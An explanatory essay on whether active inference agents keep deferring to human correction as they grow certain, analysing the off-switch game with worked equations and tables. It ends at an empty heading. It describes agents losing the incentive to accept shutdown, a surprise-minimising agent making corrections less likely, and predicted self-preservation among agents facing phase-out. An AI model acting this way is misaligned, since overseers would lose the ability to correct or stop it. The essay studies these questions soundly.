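# Whether an active inference agent keeps deferring to people once it is sure what they want

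## What is an active inference agent, and why might uncertainty make it defer to people?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which an agent carries a probabilistic model of its surroundings and uses it to pick actions that should lead to observations it prefers and observations it can learn from. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues introduced it in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain, and researchers in robotics and machine learning have since used it to build artificial agents. A few of them now propose it as a basis for AI systems that stay open to human correction. Their hope rests largely on uncertainty, because an agent that does not yet know what people want has a reason to find out before it acts.

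Suppose a software assistant that organizes a researcher's files is about to delete a folder of old drafts that nobody has opened for a year. The researcher may want the folder deleted, or she may be planning to return to it next month. The assistant can delete the folder, switch itself off without deleting it, or tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to let it go ahead or switch it off.

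An agent defers when it proposes an action and lets a person allow it or switch the agent off, instead of acting directly. Corrigibility is a broader and more durable disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or working around them. *Human Control* (2023) traces the idea to a 2015 proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues that agents should "judiciously follow, and not try to undermine, human instructions". An agent can defer without being corrigible. For example, the assistant might wait for the researcher's answer only because the answer is useful to it, and stop waiting once it can predict what she will say.

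*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) gives an everyday example of this disposition. A person wants a space tidied and cleaned, and the agent is unsure what that covers, so it asks. It keeps asking until more questions would probably break an earlier instruction not to be a bother. Then it starts with reversible changes, such as putting rubbish in a bin instead of incinerating it.

The best-known argument that uncertainty produces deference comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which traces a robot's incentive to accept correction to its uncertainty about its own utility function, the numerical measure of what it is trying to achieve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that the incentive also depends on how confident the robot is that the human will decide well if asked. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that an assistant should remain uncertain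 about the condition and preferences of the person it serves, and should keep open the channels through which that person can correct, redirect or stop it. But the robot in the off-switch game maximises expected utility. An active inference agent ranks its options by a different score, which gives weight to information for its own sake, so the argument may not carry over unchanged.

### How an active inference agent chooses

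The agent's model of the world is a *generative model*, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden states and the observations they cause. The agent cannot observe the hidden states. For the assistant, one hidden state is whether the researcher wants the folder gone. Her messages, edits and complaints are observations.

When an observation arrives, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule: a hidden state's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observation given that state. Suppose the assistant starts at 50 per cent that the researcher wants the folder gone, and she mentions that she is clearing out old projects. In the assistant's model, she has a 70 per cent chance of saying this if she wants the folder gone and a 30 per cent chance if she does not, so its belief rises to 70 per cent. In larger models the exact calculation usually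 takes too much computation, so active inference agents approximate it by minimising variational free energy, a measure of how badly the model's beliefs fit the observations so far.

In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) use "belief" and "surprise" as technical terms that don't imply thoughts or feelings in the everyday sense. A belief is a probability distribution over some variable. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability under the model.

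Active inference also uses probabilities to describe what an agent wants, which may seem odd to readers used to rewards and utilities. The agent's *prior preferences*, written C, are a distribution over outcomes that gives high probability to the outcomes it wants. The agent acts well when it makes these optimistic predictions come true. Da Costa and colleagues use body temperature as an example. Humans have a prior preference for about 37°C, so a temperature far from that is surprising in the technical sense, and people act to avoid it.

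To plan, the agent considers *policies*, which are sequences of actions, and gives each a score called *expected free energy*, G. Lower is better. In the form that suits the present question,

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln P(o\mid C)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}\big(Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big)\big]$$

Here π is the policy, o is an observation it may lead to, and s is the hidden state. Q stands for the agent's predictions and beliefs, and 𝔼 is an average over the observations it predicts under the policy. P(o | C) is the probability of an observation under the prior preferences. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. In this case, it measures how far the agent's belief about s after seeing o is from its belief before.

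The first average is the policy's *pragmatic value*, which is high when the policy leads to preferred outcomes. The second is its *epistemic value*, the amount the agent expects to learn. G is the negative of their sum.

Suppose the assistant's preferences give probability 0.9 to the researcher being satisfied and 0.1 to her being annoyed. Suppose also that deleting the folder has a 70 per cent chance of satisfying her and a 30 per cent chance of annoying her. Deleting it then has a pragmatic value of about −0.76, while an action certain to satisfy her has a pragmatic value of ln 0.9, or about −0.11.

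The epistemic value of asking her a question that she will answer truthfully equals all the uncertainty the assistant has about her wishes. It is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. At 50 per cent confidence the value is 0.69 nats, the same as for a fair coin toss. It falls to 0.61 at 70 per cent and to less than 0.06 at 99 per cent.

Both values are in nats, so the agent can add them without needing a separate curiosity bonus. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents this as one of the theory's main attractions and sets out the procedure. The agent infers its preferences given its history. For every sequence of future actions, it predicts what would happen and computes G. It then takes the next action with the most support across those sequences, observes the result, and starts again.

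The *precision* of a distribution is how concentrated it is. A belief that puts 98 per cent on one of two answers is precise, and an even split between them is the least precise belief possible. Preferences and the choice of policy can also be more or less precise. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) describes a Bayesian version of reinforcement learning, the training of systems to maximise a reward signal, as a special case of active inference in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, the reward, and hardly any preference about anything else.

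### What the agent can be unsure about

In active inference, "the agent is uncertain about preferences" can mean two different things, and only one gives the agent a reason to consult anyone.

An active inference agent can be uncertain about what a person wants. The person's wishes are then a hidden state like any other, which the agent can investigate. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) describe computer interfaces this way in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*. The system holds uncertain beliefs about its user's goals, and a central purpose of the interaction is to reduce that uncertainty so that the system can support those goals. The system's own preferences are separate, and can be set by a designer or learned from data. Murray-Smith and colleagues want these preferences to generally agree with the user's, but they don't require an exact match. For example, a teaching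 program may have to prefer some short-term discomfort that the learner would rather avoid in the moment.

Uncertainty can also mean that the agent is unsure about its own prior preferences, C. A designer can start C flat, with no outcome favoured over another, and let experience shape it. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, built such an agent and put it in FrozenLake, a small simulated grid of ice, holes and a goal, with the usual reward removed. After each episode, the agent raised its preference for the states it had just visited. When the grid stayed the same, the agent developed precise preferences and settled into a small part of it. When the experimenters kept rearranging the tiles, the preferences stayed vague and the agent kept exploring.

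An earlier simulation, in *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019), shows how arbitrary the result can be. Some agents came to prefer falling into holes because they happened to encounter holes first. Others came to prefer the Frisbee, which the game's designers had intended as the prize.

These agents had no person to ask, and asking would not have helped them. An agent that learns its own preferences by coming to prefer whatever is familiar will lose its uncertainty without any input from a person. So the case for deference has to rest on uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than about what the agent itself prefers. This distinction doesn't arise in *The Off-Switch Game*, where the robot's utility is the human's utility, so doubt about one is doubt about the other. But an active inference agent can be sure of its own preferences and unsure of the person's. The file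 assistant, for example, can have a definite preference that the researcher be satisfied and still be quite unsure what would satisfy her.

Because of this separation, a designer has to put in the link between her wishes and the agent's preferences. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested what happens without that link. They had pairs of simulated agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent scored its options by adding (1 − λ) times its own expected free energy to λ times its partner's, where λ runs from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure concern for the other). Agents that could learn their partner's dispositions but had λ set to 0 cooperated hardly more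 than agents without that ability. Cooperation lasted when both agents had a high enough λ.

The experiment involves two programs and a table of payoffs, with no human and no off switch, so it is only indirect evidence about deference. Still, the lesson probably carries over. An agent that studies a person closely will learn something about her, but if it gives no weight to how things turn out for her, that knowledge gives it no reason to serve her.

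### The proposals

Two recent papers argue that active inference would make AI systems more open to people.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) gives the fuller argument. It starts from the idea that a person's generative model contains her preferences, since in active inference a model of the world also describes how the world ought to go. An AI system that learned her model would therefore learn what she wants. Da Costa and colleagues call an agent that forms beliefs about other agents' mental states "empathetic", and they expect such an agent to be curious about people and cautious with them.

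Both traits are supposed to follow from G, which can be written as *risk* plus *ambiguity*. Risk is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. Ambiguity is how unclear its observations would remain even if it knew the hidden state. The agent's curiosity is its preference for policies that lower ambiguity, which bring clear evidence about the other person. Asking her a direct question is an obvious way to get such evidence.

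The caution comes from the logarithm in the risk term. Suppose the assistant's preferences give a probability of one in a thousand to the researcher losing irreplaceable work. That outcome carries a penalty of 6.9 nats, compared with about 0.1 for an outcome with preferred probability 0.9, so even a 5 per cent chance of it adds roughly a third of a nat to G. The agent therefore steers away from disasters that its preferences make very improbable, provided that it foresees them.

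Da Costa and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that "might initially ask clarifying questions about a user's request" to be sure it has understood the task. This falls a little short of deference, because the assistant could ask the researcher what she meant and then delete the folder on its best interpretation, without leaving the decision to her. They also don't claim that empathy is enough. They point out that a competitor or an adversary could use the same understanding of people to manipulate them, and they accept that even a benevolent agent of this type might act against an explicit order.

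Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, claims more directly that the drive to minimise surprise "promotes corrigibility and responsiveness to corrective feedback". Wen's design combines active inference with large language models. Each agent stores its beliefs and preferences in plain language so that people can read them, and preferences pass down a hierarchy of agents from human values at the top. An agent attaches a precision to each instruction it passes down to show how confident it is in that instruction. The agent below treats a high-precision instruction like a firm command but has more room to respond to new evidence when the precision is low.

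The step from surprise to corrigibility is the weak point in Wen's argument. Wen has in mind an agent that is surprised by an unexpected correction and reduces that surprise by revising its model. But active inference agents also reduce surprise by acting on the world. An agent that made corrections less likely would meet fewer surprising ones, and the drive to minimise surprise does not by itself rule that out. Wen recognises a similar risk, predicting that self-preservation may emerge among the agents and asking future researchers to watch for "survival strategies developed by obsolete agents facing phase-out". To keep such tendencies in check, Wen relies on safeguards added to the drive, namely readable preferences and an auditable track record.

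Neither paper reports testing these ideas. Da Costa and colleagues call their discussion of alignment "necessarily conceptual" because it requires agents that can represent other agents with different generative models, a capability that "remains to be developed". To support their broader programme, they cite AXIOM, a working system that learns arcade games within 10,000 steps of play. That is evidence that agents can learn a game's structure quickly, but it offers little evidence that they can learn a person's wishes. Wen describes the paper's predictions as hypothetical and proposes measuring how agents respond to human feedback in the middle of a task, but does not run the measurement.

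The word "initially" is important in the clarifying-questions example. Da Costa and colleagues write that in a new environment, reducing ambiguity dominates at first and drives exploration until the agent has enough information to manage risk. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls for an assistant that stays uncertain about the person it serves, but an agent that minimises expected free energy values removing any uncertainty it can, and the researcher's answers are among its best means of doing so. After a few hundred folders, the assistant may know her habits well enough to predict her reply almost every time. If it proposed and waited because it was unsure what she wanted, it is unclear whether it will still do so once it is sure.

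## When does the off-switch game favour letting a person decide?

Once the assistant can predict the researcher's reply, whether it should keep waiting depends on what it gains by waiting. The off-switch game gives a way to calculate that gain for a robot that maximises expected utility.

The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In a CIRL game, a human and a robot act in the same environment, and both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it by watching what she does. Its goal is always to get reward for her, and it gets better at this as it learns. For example, a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every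 morning should learn to fetch her coffee, but not come to want coffee itself.

Because the two players share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two office items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples. But a robot that saw this would probably infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own two items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

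Recent papers call these *assistance games*. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that exact solutions usually require too much computation, because the robot has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold. They identify a class of games in which the person can reveal her goal in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient algorithms for a repeated version. The off-switch game has only one round and one proposed action, so it can be solved with a few lines of algebra.

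### Moves and payoffs

*The Off-Switch Game* gives the robot three options. It can act directly, which includes disabling the off switch or otherwise getting around the person. It can propose the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off.

| Robot's choice | Payoff if the person chooses "off" | Payoff if the person chooses "proceed" |
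|---|---|---|
| Act directly | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

U is the action's utility to the person, where switching the robot off has a utility of zero. If the action is deleting the old drafts, U is positive when the researcher wants them gone and negative when she still needs them. She knows U but can't simply write it into the program, and the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

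Let π be the chance that the person lets the action proceed. It can depend on U, since she will usually be readier to allow a good action than a bad one. The robot's incentive to defer is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The first term is the expected value of proposing and waiting. The second is the value of the better alternative, which is acting if U is positive on average and switching off if it is negative. The robot prefers to defer when Δ is above zero.

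Waiting is better only if the person's choice carries information about U. If the person chose at random, π would be the same for good and bad actions, and the expected payoff of waiting would be a weighted average of the payoffs of acting and being off. That average can't exceed the higher of the two, so Δ would be zero or negative.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the payoff table assumes the robot is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and that getting a machine to do this is a difficult open problem. The game also makes the off switch the robot's only source of information about U, and leaves out facts about the world that the person may know and the robot may not.

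### Why a rational person is worth asking

Suppose the person is rational, meaning she lets the action proceed exactly when U is zero or more. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, Δ is then never negative, and it is positive if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

The proof is short. With a rational person, π is 1 when U is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so πU is simply the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, that number is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, which means that deferring does no worse than acting and no worse than switching off. In symbols,

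$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\big) \ge 0$$

The first quantity in the minimum is the harm the robot expects the person to prevent by switching it off, and the second is the benefit it expects her to allow. The first is positive if U could be negative, and the second is positive if U could be positive. When both are positive, deferring is strictly the best option.

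In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about her utility from the booking is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the booking instead, there is a 60 per cent chance Alice will accept, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average. Proposing is therefore worth 18, and Δ is 8.

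A more confident Rob, with a belief uniform between −10 and 90, is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5. Rob should still propose, but the advantage of doing so has fallen to 0.5.

Theorem 1 is close to a result about information that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If information is free, and an expected utility maximiser is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, then it never expects to do worse by learning before it chooses:

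$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[U_f \mid e] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[U_f]$$

Here f ranges over the available actions, U_f is the utility of action f, and e ranges over the answers the agent might receive. The left side is the expected utility of choosing after the answer, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. In the off-switch game, the answer is the person's decision. If the robot knew she was rational, it would choose to go ahead after "proceed" and stop after "off", which is what deferring makes it do. So with a rational person, Δ is the value the robot gets from her answer.

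### How the incentive shrinks

An answer has no value if it could not change what the robot does. As the robot becomes surer of the sign of U, the person becomes less likely to change the robot's choice, and Δ usually falls too.

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ, and the person is rational. For a positive mean, the incentive is

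$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action is bad | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the incentive to defer to about a twentieth. Halving it again to 0.25 cuts the incentive by a further factor of more than 2,000. The figures are the same for a mean of −1, where the robot's alternative to deferring is to switch itself off.

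These numbers depend on the thin tails of the normal distribution. Confidence that an action is good does not always make Δ small, because Δ also depends on how bad the action would be if the robot were wrong. For example, if an action has a 99.9 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 0.1 per cent chance of being worth −500, acting has an expected value of 0.499, deferring to a rational person has an expected value of 0.999, and Δ is 0.5. So a robot that is almost certain it is right can still have a strong reason to ask, if its model includes the rare bad outcome.

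When the robot is completely certain of U, the average drops out of the formula:

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} -U(1-\pi) & U \ge 0 \\ U\pi & U < 0 \end{cases}$$

The version printed in *The Off-Switch Game* attaches these two expressions to the wrong cases. Deferring loses U whenever the person wrongly stops a good action, and loses the size of U whenever she wrongly allows a bad one. Neither expression can be positive, so under certainty, deferring is optimal only if the person is rational (Corollary 1).

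Even then, "optimal" means only that deferring ties with the best alternative. A robot that knows U and trusts the person to decide correctly gets the same payoff whether or not it asks her. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person who sends the robot information about her preferences, with deferring requiring one more message. If sending a message lowers the payoff, the tie breaks, and a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit is at least as large as the reduction. In the last row of the table, a reduction of two millionths of the action's expected value would be about enough to stop the robot asking.

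A robot can also end up certain without having learned much. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot estimated a person's utilities from 30 noisy comparisons between options, then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. When the robot kept only its best estimate and discarded the uncertainty, it never deferred. The three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty each led it to defer in some simulations. This fits Corollary 1, because the person's choices were noisy. It also suggests that an ordinary engineering choice about how to summarise what the robot has learned can remove its incentive to defer long before the evidence justifies it.

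### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no other passengers. The toddler should not have a button that stops the car.

To handle such cases, the paper models a *noisily rational* person, who is usually right when a lot is at stake and close to tossing a coin when U is near zero. Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer when the robot's belief is normal:

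$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

In the first term, σ² is the variance of the robot's belief about U. The slope π′ is how quickly the person's chance of letting the action proceed rises as the action gets better for her. Their product is what the robot gains because her decision depends on U. It is large when the robot is very uncertain about U and her decision responds strongly to U, and zero if the robot is certain or her decision doesn't respond to U.

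The second term is the probability of C multiplied by the size of μ, which is the robot's expected loss if her decisions had nothing to do with U. C is the event that she *corrects* the robot by overruling its best guess. If μ is positive, the best guess is to act, and she corrects the robot by switching it off. If μ is negative, the best guess is to stay off, and she corrects it by letting the action proceed.

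The formula comes from an identity for normal distributions, E[Uπ] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Subtracting the value of the robot's best guess, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, leaves the two terms above.

For the car, the first term is tiny, because there is little doubt that it should drive safely to the preschool, and a toddler's use of a red button is almost no evidence of whether the driving is good. The second term is large, because the trip is valuable and toddlers like pressing buttons. So Δ is negative, and the car does better to keep driving. This is the right result for a toddler. But π is the robot's model of the person, so a car that wrongly modelled a competent adult as this unreliable would ignore the adult too.

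Some numbers show how the terms trade off. The paper gives the person a logistic error curve. Benavoli and colleagues use Gaussian noise instead, which produces a similar curve and easier arithmetic. Suppose the person judges U with an error of standard deviation s, and lets the action proceed if her judgement comes out positive. With μ = 1, Theorem 2 gives these values:

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Person's error (s) | Gain from her information | Cost of random correction | Δ |
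|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.239 | 0.186 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.079 | −0.027 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.310 | −0.299 |

The first row shows the rational person again, and the last shows something like the toddler. The middle rows are more relevant to the assistant and the researcher. The person is equally reliable in both, but once the robot's uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.5, it does better to act without her. Learning can therefore reverse the incentive to defer when the person is fallible, whereas it only weakened that incentive when the person was rational.

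If μ is zero, the second term disappears. The robot has no best guess about whether to act, so it should consult anyone whose decisions are even slightly better than random.

Theorem 2 needs a normal belief, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* criticises as often unrealistic, along with the logistic error curve. Wängberg and colleagues show there that five numbers are enough for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. One is the probability that the action is good, p₊, which leaves p₋ for the probability that it is bad. The others are the action's average utility in each case, e₊ and e₋, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each, r₊ and r₋. It follows from their expected values that acting beats deferring when

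$$p_+\,e_+\,(1-r_+) \;>\; p_-\,|e_-|\,r_-$$

The left side is the benefit the robot expects to lose when the person stops a good action. The right side is the harm it expects to avoid when she stops a bad one. (The printed form of this condition has a mistake in the left-hand term.)

In the second hotel example, Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking it is worth 45 on average if she does and −5 if she doesn't. If her answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time, Rob expects to lose 0.81 from wrong refusals and save 0.49 from right ones, so booking without asking is only slightly better, at 40 against about 39.7.

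Rob turns down a free, informative answer, but Neth explains that this doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers an agent that hears the answer and then chooses freely. If Rob could do that, asking would do no harm, because Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice replied and still expect 40. Deferring commits Rob to following her answer, and Rob expects that commitment to do more harm than good. In Theorem 1, listening to a person and obeying them lead to the same choice only because a rational person is never wrong about U.

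### Why designers can't simply add more doubt

Since more variance strengthens the incentive to defer, a designer might try to build a robot that stays very unsure. *The Off-Switch Game* tests this idea by modelling a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how utilities vary across customers, perhaps from market research, and knows that the robot will get one noisy observation of what its customer wants. To keep the robot unsure, the designer can program it to treat the observation as noisier than it is.

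The team computed the robot's incentive to defer and the robot's average utility. The incentive kept rising as the designer added uncertainty, but utility peaked when the robot's uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior, the belief that the evidence supports. Adding more uncertainty beyond that point lowered utility.

This loss would not occur in the simplest version of the game, where the robot has one possible action and the person is rational. The robot should always defer in that case, so extra doubt would change nothing. The loss appears when the person can make mistakes, because a robot that underrates its own evidence will leave decisions to her that it would have made better. It also appears when the robot has several possible actions, because it has to work out which one to propose.

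For example, suppose the researcher wants to delete exactly one of ten folders, and the assistant has a hint that picks out the right one 80 per cent of the time. An assistant that trusts the hint will propose the right folder eight times in ten. One designed to treat the hint as noise will do so one time in ten, and the researcher will have to reject the other proposals. The second assistant does no harm as long as she is paying attention, but it isn't much help.

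The team found that, for the same minimum incentive to defer, a robot with more actions to choose from gave up more utility. They expect that using uncertainty to preserve human oversight will become harder as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

They advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise lists calibrated uncertainty, meaning doubt that matches the evidence, among the conditions for the off-switch result. But a calibrated robot becomes surer as good evidence comes in. A designer who wants to hold its doubt at a fixed level has to make it ignore more and more of what it has learned, which makes it less useful.

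## What does the game look like in active inference terms?

The robot in the off-switch game values the person's answer only because it leads to a better outcome. An active inference agent also values the information in the answer. This can keep the agent asking for longer than the robot would, but it can also give the agent a reason to act first and find out afterwards.

No published paper appears to put the off-switch game into active inference terms, so the translation below and the numbers calculated from it are new, though the formulas behind them come from published work. In the closest work, a Prisoner's Dilemma study by Albarracin and colleagues, agents treat a partner's dispositions as hidden variables and infer them from the partner's moves. The researchers compare their model with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and conclude that active inference doesn't predict different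 behaviour. It does add a "common currency", a single score that covers how the partner fares, what the agent prefers and what it stands to learn. Another kind of Bayesian agent could make the same trade-offs, but its designer would have to add the curiosity and the concern for the partner separately.

### Translating the parts

Suppose again that the assistant is thinking of deleting the folder of old drafts. Say deleting it is worth +1 to the researcher if she wants it gone and −1 if she still needs it, and switching off is worth 0.

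| Off-switch game | Active inference version |
|---|---|
| The action's utility to the person, U | A hidden state: the action is good (+1) or bad (−1) for her |
| The robot's belief about U | The agent's confidence p that the action is good |
| The payoff the robot maximises | A log prior preference, κU plus a constant |
| The person's decision | An observation that is wrong with probability ε |
| Act, propose and wait, or switch off | Three policies, each with its own G |

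The hidden state represents what the researcher wants, and the assistant has to predict her decision from it. Active inference agents can already make this kind of prediction. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps its own beliefs separate from its model of another agent's beliefs, and uses that model to predict what the other will do. In one test, two agents had to swap corners on a three-by-three grid where their shortest routes crossed in the middle. Two ordinary agents both headed for the middle and got stuck. When one could predict the other's route, it went around. Neither agent asks permission in this experiment, but the assistant needs the same ability to model someone else's choice.

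The agent's own preferences come from turning utility into probability. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, makes the preferred probability of an outcome proportional to the exponential of its reward times a constant. Written with κ for the constant,

$$\ln P(o \mid C) = \kappa U(o) - \ln Z$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since ln Z is the same for every outcome, it can't change the ranking of policies and drops out. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (2024) likewise converts the payoffs of a game directly into preferences, for agents that don't know their opponents' payoffs. With κ = 1, the assistant's preferences give a probability of about 67 per cent to the researcher benefiting, 24 per cent to nothing changing and 9 per cent to her being harmed.

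A designer has to specify these preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should want, with a few exceptions. In one exception, *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) propose a way for an agent to learn its prior preferences from experts and apply it to inverse reinforcement learning. The assistant shouldn't get its preferences this way, for the same reason that a robot fetching coffee shouldn't come to want coffee. Instead, the designer gives the assistant a fixed preference for the researcher faring well, and the assistant learns what that involves.

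The assistant observes the researcher's decision, which can be wrong. She stops a good action with probability ε and allows a bad one with the same probability. The noisily rational person in the original game makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but here the stakes are always 1, so a single error rate is enough. The assistant has no preference between hearing "proceed" and "off". If its designer had also given it a preference for approval, waiting would look worse whenever it expected a refusal.

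Active inference agents usually choose among policies with some randomness. *Interactive inference* (2022), which models two agents working together, represents an agent's confidence in its values of G with a precision γ. The calculations below assume that γ is so high that the assistant always takes the policy with the lowest G.

### The two-state case

Suppose for now that the assistant never finds out how a deletion turned out, perhaps because it moves on to another job. Then it can learn only from the researcher's answer.

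If the assistant acts, the researcher gains 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so the expected utility is 2p − 1. If it waits, she gains 1 when the action is good and she allows it, which has probability p(1 − ε). She loses 1 when the action is bad and she allows it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)ε. In the remaining cases she switches the assistant off and nothing happens. The difference between the two probabilities simplifies to p − ε. Reversing the sign of G so that higher is better, the three policies score

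$$\begin{aligned}
-G(\text{act}) &= \kappa(2p-1)\\
-G(\text{wait}) &= \kappa(p-\varepsilon) + I(p,\varepsilon)\\
-G(\text{stop}) &= 0
\end{aligned}$$

I is the epistemic value of waiting, which is the information in her answer:

$$I(p,\varepsilon) = h(q) - h(\varepsilon), \qquad q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$$

Here q is the chance that she says "proceed", and h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the uncertainty, in nats, of an event with probability x. The assistant's uncertainty about what she will say is h(q). Some of that uncertainty, h(ε), comes from her mistakes and carries no information about what she wants, so the formula subtracts it. If she never makes mistakes, I equals h(p), all of the assistant's uncertainty about her wishes.

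Leaving out I for a moment, waiting beats acting when p − ε is more than 2p − 1, which means that p is below 1 − ε. Waiting beats stopping when p is above ε. So the agent defers only while

$$\varepsilon < p < 1 - \varepsilon$$

The researcher's judgement is right with probability 1 − ε. The assistant therefore stops deferring once it is surer of its own judgement than of hers. If she makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time, it acts without her when its confidence in the action is above 95 per cent and switches itself off when that confidence is below 5 per cent.

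A utility-maximising robot would reach the same result. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, the condition under which acting beats deferring also reduces to p > 1 − ε when gains and losses are the same size and the person is equally reliable in both cases. When ε is one half, waiting has half the pragmatic value of acting, so the agent never gains by deferring to a person who decides by tossing a coin, as in the original game.

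The table adds the information back in, with κ = 1. Stopping scores 0 in every row.

| Confidence p | Error rate ε | Act | Wait, without information | Information in her answer | Wait, in total | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.27 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.23 | Wait |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 1.10 | Wait |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Act and wait tie |
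| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 1.03 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 1.06 | Wait |
| 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | Act |

Active inference changes the choice in only one row, where the robot is 97 per cent confident and the researcher makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time. A robot that cared only about her utility would delete the folder, because her mistakes would do more harm than her corrections would do good. The active inference agent still waits, because the 0.07 nats of information it expects to gain outweigh the 0.02 it expects to lose by letting her decide.

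With these settings, the information moves the point at which the assistant stops deferring from 95 per cent to about 98.6 per cent, and the lower limit from 5 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. The limits depend on κ, which sets how many nats of information make up for a given loss to the researcher. But at p = 1 the assistant is certain what it will learn, so an answer gives it zero information whatever the value of κ. Deferring and acting are then equally good if the researcher is perfect, and the assistant has a reason to act without her if she isn't.

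Researchers are starting to use epistemic value to choose questions in practice. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) applies the same split of G to AI agents that ask users for clarification. An inner loop updates the agent's beliefs for each possible answer, and an outer loop picks the question with the highest expected value. Asking clarifying questions is still less than deference, because the agent makes the final decision.

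### When acting also teaches the agent

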